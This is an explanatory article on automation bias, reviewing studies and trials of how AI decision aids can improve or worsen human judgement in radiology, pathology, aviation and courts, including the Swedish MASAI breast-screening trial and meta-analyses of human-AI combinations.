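# How AI Tools Can Worsen Human Decisions When the Stakes Are High

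## Decision aids, delegated decisions and the history of the concern

Doctors, judges, benefits officials and soldiers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them decide. A program may outline a suspicious patch on a scan, score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent or propose a military target. Such help often improves a decision, but it can also make it worse than the one the same person would have made alone. Psychologists were studying how this happens decades before today's AI existed.

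A high-stakes decision is one whose errors cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, as with a missed cancer, a wrongful detention or a mistaken strike. If a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the claimant loses a day if the office restores it the next morning, but may lose a home if the office takes a year to notice. The software could be identical in both cases, so the stakes depend on the decision and its consequences.

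### Four degrees of automation

Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram, and the clinic must decide whether to call her back for more tests. Software could take part in that decision to four degrees:

1. It informs. The software outlines a patch of tissue and shows a score for how suspicious the patch looks. A radiologist reads the image and decides.
2. It recommends. The software gives an answer, "recall" or "no recall", which the radiologist accepts or rejects.
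3. It decides unless stopped. The software classes the scan as normal, and the clinic's computer sends the all-clear letter at six o'clock unless a radiologist steps in first.
4. It decides alone. The letter goes out, and no radiologist has had a chance to stop it.

A system that informs or recommends is a decision aid, because a person still makes the decision. The other two arrangements produce delegated decisions, which take effect without a person making them, even if someone could have intervened. The difference between recommending and deciding unless stopped shows when the radiologist goes home sick. The woman has to wait if the system only recommends, but she still gets her letter if it decides unless stopped.

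This is a simplified version of a scheme that the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They worked with a ten-level scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. A computer that suggests a single option is at level 4, and one that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time is at level 6. Their main addition was to divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. Mammography software, for example, might do nearly all of the analysis and none of the choosing.

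Critics objected that a single ladder of levels assumes that more automation must mean less human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The four degrees call for the same caution because they classify decisions by who formally makes them. A radiologist who accepts every recommendation after a two-second glance still counts as using a decision aid.

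### From the control room to the cockpit

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the worry, drew mostly on industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with the engineers, who saw human operators as unreliable and tried to design systems without them. But the engineers could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify. Operators were left with the rest, which in practice meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

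Operators need skill to take over from an automatic process, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching the process may have become a novice again, yet handling a failure takes better than average skill. Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because this kind of knowledge grows only through use and feedback. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would not have. An operator who must act at once on an alarm also starts with almost no context, whereas people who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

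Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. There is also a logical problem. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, it is unclear by what standard the human should decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

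Her five-page paper argues from other people's studies, some of which are evidence against her argument. In one, people controlled a simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She also granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A radiologist with a decision aid is in a better position than her plant operator, because the radiologist looks at the same scan as the software and doesn't have to take over in a hurry. But the problem of the missing standard remains, as it does wherever people have to check a system whose judgments are usually better than their own.

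By the 1990s aircraft computers were diagnosing faults as well as flying the plane, and psychologists working with NASA began to measure how this affected pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios designed so that they could be misled. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, even when the recommendation is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as missing a real fire because no warning appeared.

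The clearest numbers come from an experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, report when they passed points on a map, and respond when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

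| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events where the aid stayed silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" follows by subtraction from the other averages. (Skitka at one point gives the aided group's accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but the averages work out at 59%.) Users gained about eleven events with the aid and lost about six, so it improved their total score. Whether it would help in a real cockpit depends on which events are dangerous, and the total doesn't show this because it counts every event equally.

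The experiment tested students rather than pilots, and its aid failed on 12 events in 100, too often to stay in use for long in an airliner. Any button press on a silent event counted as noticing it, which inflated both groups' scores. Still, both groups faced the same silent events under the same scoring, and the aided group missed about 41% of them, compared with 3% for the unaided group. The aided students also followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, even though they had a second source of information that they knew to be perfect, which a doctor or judge rarely has.

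Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found that adding a second person made no measurable difference to either commission or omission errors. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. A plausible reason is that forewarned people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when the aid gives no message.

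### Trusting too much and trusting too little

People can trust automation too little as well as too much, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field terms for both errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform, which is close to Bainbridge's complaint.

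False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can outnumber true alarms when faults are rare. If a detector catches every fault and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, but only one case in 1,000 has a fault, it will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. People who work with it soon, and understandably, learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley blame much of this on how the alarm is set, since whoever balances false alarms against misses often forgets how rare faults are.

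Both failures have happened outside the laboratory. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people follow advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This is hard because efforts to prevent either failure can easily make the other more likely.

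### How the concern spread

Each profession feared something slightly different. Plant engineers and aviation psychologists feared that operators would become unable to step in or would stop monitoring the system. Military researchers were concerned with both of Parasuraman and Riley's categories, disuse and misuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that people often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them.

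In medicine, the fear was a missed diagnosis. By 2004, researchers had shown that wrong output from detection software could lead readers of mammograms to miss cancers. Lawyers worried about fairness to the people affected by a decision. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron examined computer systems that granted and cut off welfare payments, and feared that officials hearing appeals would defer to the computer. In the criminal courts, the worry was that a judge might rely on a risk score whose workings the defendant could not inspect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores at sentencing in 2016 but required written warnings about their limits.

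As the software improved, some psychologists began to worry about people disagreeing with AI when it is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this as the pressing problem now. It cites a study in which experienced radiologists were about 60% accurate in diagnosing a lung cancer from CT scans, against 80% for an AI system. If the radiologist overrules such a system often enough, the pair will do worse than the software alone. Such disuse does more harm than it did with earlier software because the advice being rejected is better.

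The standard of comparison has also changed. Skitka compared people using the aid with people working without it, whereas In-Mind compares people using the aid with the machine alone. A radiologist whose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with the help of a system that is 80% accurate has improved by Skitka's standard but still falls short by In-Mind's. The second comparison matters most if someone might let the machine decide alone, which In-Mind rejects as impractical and often unethical.

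AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, took up the subject late and added a new worry. Many plans for controlling AI depend on human oversight, which relies on a person to notice, correct or stop a system's errors. If working with AI erodes people's judgement, that safeguard weakens just as the systems take on more work. The International AI Safety Report, a research synthesis that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, now includes this concern. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set their own goals and act on them.

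Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident that automation bias exists but much less sure how widespread it is. They write that people show it "in some contexts", and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Their evidence comes from aviation, where the systems were not AI, and from AI-assisted medical diagnosis and chatbots. In one chatbot study, people who wrote with the program's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. Bengio and colleagues also highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. That is good evidence about what makes people stop checking, but a radiologist or judge has stronger reasons to make the effort, because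 their mistakes can do more harm than a mislabelled data point.

They are even more cautious about the largest fear. They report the argument that weaker human judgement could impair the oversight of AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could add up to harm across society, but they call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods to detect such effects.

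## How to tell whether an AI tool made decisions worse

Whether an AI tool made decisions worse can depend on what they are compared with. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore did no worse than those without it, but much worse than GPT-4 alone.

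Researchers also use a third baseline, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They call it augmentation when a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either one alone. The doctors in this trial showed no clear augmentation and fell far short of synergy.

When a hospital is deciding whether to buy software for its radiologists, the right baseline is the radiologists' accuracy without it. But the AI's accuracy on its own also matters, even where the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the decision to a person.

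### From advice to accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, a short formula connects what people do with advice to how often they end up right. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. The person follows its advice in a share *a* of the cases where it is right and in a share *b* of the cases where it is wrong. Then:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The term p·a covers the cases where the AI is right and the person goes along with it. The rest of the formula covers the cases where the AI is wrong and the person overrules it, which gives the right answer because there are only two possible answers. The person's skill doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects *a* and *b*, since a skilled person should be better at telling good advice from bad.

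A hypothetical radiologist is right 85% of the time when she works alone. With software, she follows 95% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. If the software is 90% accurate, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%, which is better than she does alone and slightly worse than the software. If the software is only 80% accurate, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%, which is worse than she does alone.

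The software neither helps nor harms her decisions when it is about 82% accurate, so a tool that helps her in one hospital could harm her decisions in another where it is less accurate, even if her habits stay the same.

The formula also shows that a person using an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In 1,000 cases, the 90% accurate software makes 100 mistakes, and the radiologist corrects 40 of them. But she also rejects 45 of its 900 right answers, so she gets five fewer cases right than the software would alone. If she followed 54% of the wrong advice instead of 60%, she would correct 46 mistakes and get one more case right than the software.

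The example holds *a* and *b* fixed, but real people adjust them as they learn how often a tool fails. Both are also hard to measure, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice, which lets researchers see who changed their mind. Answering first also makes participants form their own view, which busy clinicians may not do. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results are weak evidence of what *a* and *b* would be for a radiologist or a judge.

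### When higher accuracy means more harm

Like the total scores in Skitka's experiment, an accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead, because it counts every error equally. Suppose a person judges 1,000 scans alone and then another 1,000 similar scans with an AI:

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 140 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 20 times a false alarm | 340 | 485 |

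The AI removes 55 false alarms and adds 10 misses. Accuracy rises, but total harm also rises by more than 40%. The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, the AI does net harm if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad, and net good if it is less.

Experiments can't determine that ratio, because it is a judgement about how to weigh a late cancer diagnosis against an unnecessary biopsy, or a wrongful detention against a crime that detention would have prevented. Readers can still apply their own ratio if researchers report misses and false alarms separately, but not if they report only overall accuracy.

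### What the pooled experiments found

The largest body of evidence on the three baselines comes from laboratory and online experiments. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for studies that had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They calculated 370 effect sizes from the 106 experiments in those 74 papers.

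They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. This puts results as different as error rates and quality ratings on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| People with AI compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
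| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with AI did clearly better than people without it (augmentation), but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the AI (no synergy). The −0.23 that drew attention measures the second comparison, and it is easy to misread as showing that AI made people's decisions worse.

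The results also varied greatly between tasks. When choosing from a fixed set of options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they seemed to do better. The creative gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

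Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points but still four points below the AI alone. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the results, but they did not test it.

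If this is right, synergy should be hardest to reach on tasks where AI is strongest. People also gain the most over working alone on those tasks (+0.74 on average), so the same tool can look like a success or a failure depending on whether the baseline is the person alone or the AI alone.

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, severe errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The referee was commenting on an earlier version of the paper that covered 25 studies. The authors agreed. In the final paper, they recommend measures that weight each type of error by how serious its consequences are, and they accept that a person may be worth keeping for the rare cases even if the AI is better on average. But they did not rescore the experiments this way, so their averages can't show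 whether people catch rare, severe errors or miss them.

Another referee objected to the term "weak synergy" for cases where a person with AI did better than the person alone, since people also do better with Google or Photoshop and nobody calls that synergy. The authors changed the term to "augmentation". A third referee asked them to separate the results by whether the person or the AI was better alone, because the combined figure hid important differences, and the authors added the full breakdown to the supplement.

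### Later evidence on chatbots and feedback

The studies in that meta-analysis end just as researchers were starting to experiment with chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes apply to the second comparison, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. Removing outlying experiments shrank the shortfall to −0.20.

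The pattern has held despite a change in technology, but there are reasons to be cautious about both halves of it. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to find larger gains over people alone, perhaps because some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The true gain could therefore be lower than either average. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the automated process. Results also vary so much between experiments that an average gain is a poor guide to any particular tool.

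In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the pessimism about synergy comes partly from how researchers run these experiments. They re-examined the 74 studies from 2024 and found that a typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Such a setup makes it hard to learn when to trust an AI. Only 10 of the studies included any condition with feedback on the right answer.

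When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the effect compared with the better of the human or the AI alone was positive (+0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes. When they got explanations without feedback, the effect was clearly negative (−0.31). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that offered it may explain the difference.

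Even if feedback works, many people who make high-stakes decisions get it late or not at all. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released.

Conversation may be another way to reach synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

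Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of reviews or solved logic problems. Some saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation but could not reply to it. On every question where the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. They still did better overall because the AI was right often enough.

A risk score or a box drawn on a scan is much closer to this one-way advice than to a conversation. But conversation does not guarantee a benefit either. In the trial Sánchez describes, doctors could question GPT-4 as they liked and still gained almost nothing from it.

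### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI help can benefit patients comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support.

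In MASAI, the AI scored every scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and high-risk scans went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. No woman got an all-clear from the software alone, so MASAI tested a decision aid, although the software did determine how many radiologists read each scan.

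| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Neither misses nor false alarms became more common, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs one against the other, and the accuracy figure doesn't hide any harm.

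The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a woman's all-clear and her next scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these tumours, and others grew after the screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. A gap of 11 could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by 20% or more. It did show this, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

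The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra tumours would presumably have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which can spread, and not for the earliest growths, which have stayed where they began. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless tumours treated.

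MASAI also doesn't show where the benefit came from. It compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't separate the effect of the marks on the scans from the effect of sending the riskiest ones to two people. It also had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show synergy. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, did test the software alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, AI alone found about as many cancers in that study as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found about 4% more than two radiologists did. The meta-analysis averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises readers not to use the average, because the three studies addressed different questions.

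One plausible reason MASAI went well is that the AI and the radiologists had partly different jobs. *AutoAnalysis* found better results, on both baselines, in experiments that divided the work. The task was also narrow. Sánchez finds firm evidence of benefit when software helps doctors detect something specific in an image, as in mammography and colonoscopy, but no firm evidence for open-ended diagnosis. The review included only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, the one with GPT-4.

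### What short experiments leave out

Most of the pooled evidence comes from people who used an unfamiliar tool for an hour or less, when little depended on their answers. This can make AI look worse than it would be in practice. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. A practised professional might also learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong.

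An experiment can also miss harm. If a tool fails in one case in 100 and each participant sees 30 cases, about three participants in four will never see it fail. Experimenters avoid this problem by making the tool fail more often, as Skitka did. They can then measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not how they respond to it after a thousand right answers in a row. Experimenters also need tasks with a known right answer so that they can score the results, which excludes many decisions that judges and benefits officials make.

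People change as they use a tool, and few trials are designed to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects:

- The immediate effect is the difference a tool makes the first time someone uses it.
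- The habituation effect is the further change once they have used it on every case for a while.
- The global effect is the difference between always having the tool and never having it, which equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is the difference between someone who has just lost the tool after regular use and someone who never had it.

Suppose a tool prevents six errors per 100 decisions on the first day, but its users gradually check its output less, until they make eight more errors per 100 than they did that day. They now make two more errors per 100 than they would without the tool. A single-session experiment would measure only the six errors prevented. Such an experiment could also underestimate a good tool's benefit, if people distrust it at first and later learn to use it well.

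Longer trials can still mislead if they randomise cases instead of decision-makers. When a doctor sees the AI's advice for some patients and not for others, using the tool may affect her unaided decisions too. If relying on it has weakened her judgement, those decisions will be worse than if she had never used it, and the trial will overstate the tool's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the decision-makers, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times.

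MASAI recruited women for 20 months, long enough for radiologists to get used to the software, but it randomised the women, not the radiologists. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, working with the AI could have changed how they read without it. The difference between the groups would then be larger or smaller than the AI's actual effect.

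## Accepting wrong advice: automation bias

Automation bias makes people follow more of an AI tool's wrong advice (a higher *b* in the accuracy formula). It can cause errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman after breast screening because the software wrongly marked her scan, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

### When following a machine is a mistake

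Someone who gets a wrong answer while using an AI may not have automation bias. A tired radiologist might overlook a tumour that she would also have overlooked without the software. To distinguish automation bias from inattention, researchers need to know what she, or someone like her, would have done without the advice.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, even when it is irrelevant. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, an AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate without fully accepting it. Some researchers count anchoring on a machine's output as a form of automation bias. Moving halfway isn't necessarily an error, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either.

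Following a machine can be sensible. If the software is right 95% of the time, a radiologist is right 85% of the time, and she can't tell which of the software's answers are wrong, she will make the fewest mistakes by always following it. She will then repeat every one of its mistakes, and anyone who looked only at those cases would think she had severe automation bias.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Suppose the software clears a scan, but last year's scan, one click away, shows that a lump is new. A radiologist who never opens the old scan shows the weak form, and one who opens it, sees the difference and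 still accepts the all-clear shows the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues link the weak form to negligence and find the strong form troubling because it interferes with people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

Nobody can check everything, so whether the weak form is negligent must depend on how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to find an error. The strong form is clearly a mistake when the contrary evidence is more reliable than the machine, as it was for Skitka's students, who knew that their gauges were always right. A radiologist's impression of a scan is much less certain. If the software has a better record than she does on similar scans, her patient may be better off if she defers to it. A duty to exercise judgement is a reason for her to examine the scan properly, but not a reason to back her own view afterwards.

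### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI, which was in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

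| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily swayed by suggestions that were too high. Such errors tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

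These figures compare scans that had right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones. The radiologists didn't rate the scans unaided, so their accuracy without suggestions is unknown, and part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving their ratings. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

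The inexperienced group got roughly 62% of the 40 test scans right overall, but would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion. They went against about a fifth of the machine's correct suggestions, so trusting it too much was not their only mistake.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19, though there were only a few of them.

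Both experiments mainly concern errors of commission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, where such errors were presumably much rarer, cancers diagnosed between screenings did not clearly increase. If radiologists missed some tumours because the software did not mark them, the extra cancers they found probably made up for it.

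Automation bias has also led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to review the advice carefully. That may explain much of the bias in those studies, but it can't explain why radiologists followed wrong advice about scans.

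### Time pressure

People in a hurry have less time to form their own view, so they have less to check the machine's answer against. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds per image. The estimates came from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

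Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample were more accurate on average with the AI. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But one form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate is correctly above or below that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

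Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the participant was initially right. But some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI, since people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

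Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the time limit (19 each), but they seemed to be worse under time pressure. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without, though this evidence is tentative because there were so few harmful switches. Participants also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. In a model that treats each final answer as a blend of the AI's estimate and the person's own first estimate, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the person's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A ten-second countdown also does a poor job of reproducing the pressure of a long queue of patients.

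### Fluent wording and planted errors

A chatbot can make mistakes in clear, confident prose. In conversation, people often take fluency as a sign that a speaker knows the subject, so a well-written mistake may seem less suspicious than a box marking the wrong spot on a scan.

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors would catch mistakes in AI advice. It gave 44 doctors six fictitious cases and let them consult advice from the chatbot GPT-4o. One group got advice without errors, while the other got advice with clinically significant errors deliberately added in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, and the group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

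The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, but they did not catch enough of its errors to protect their scores. The comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the trial can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help.

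Neither result shows that fluent wording was to blame. Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in more and less polished wording. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general difficulty with judging advice.

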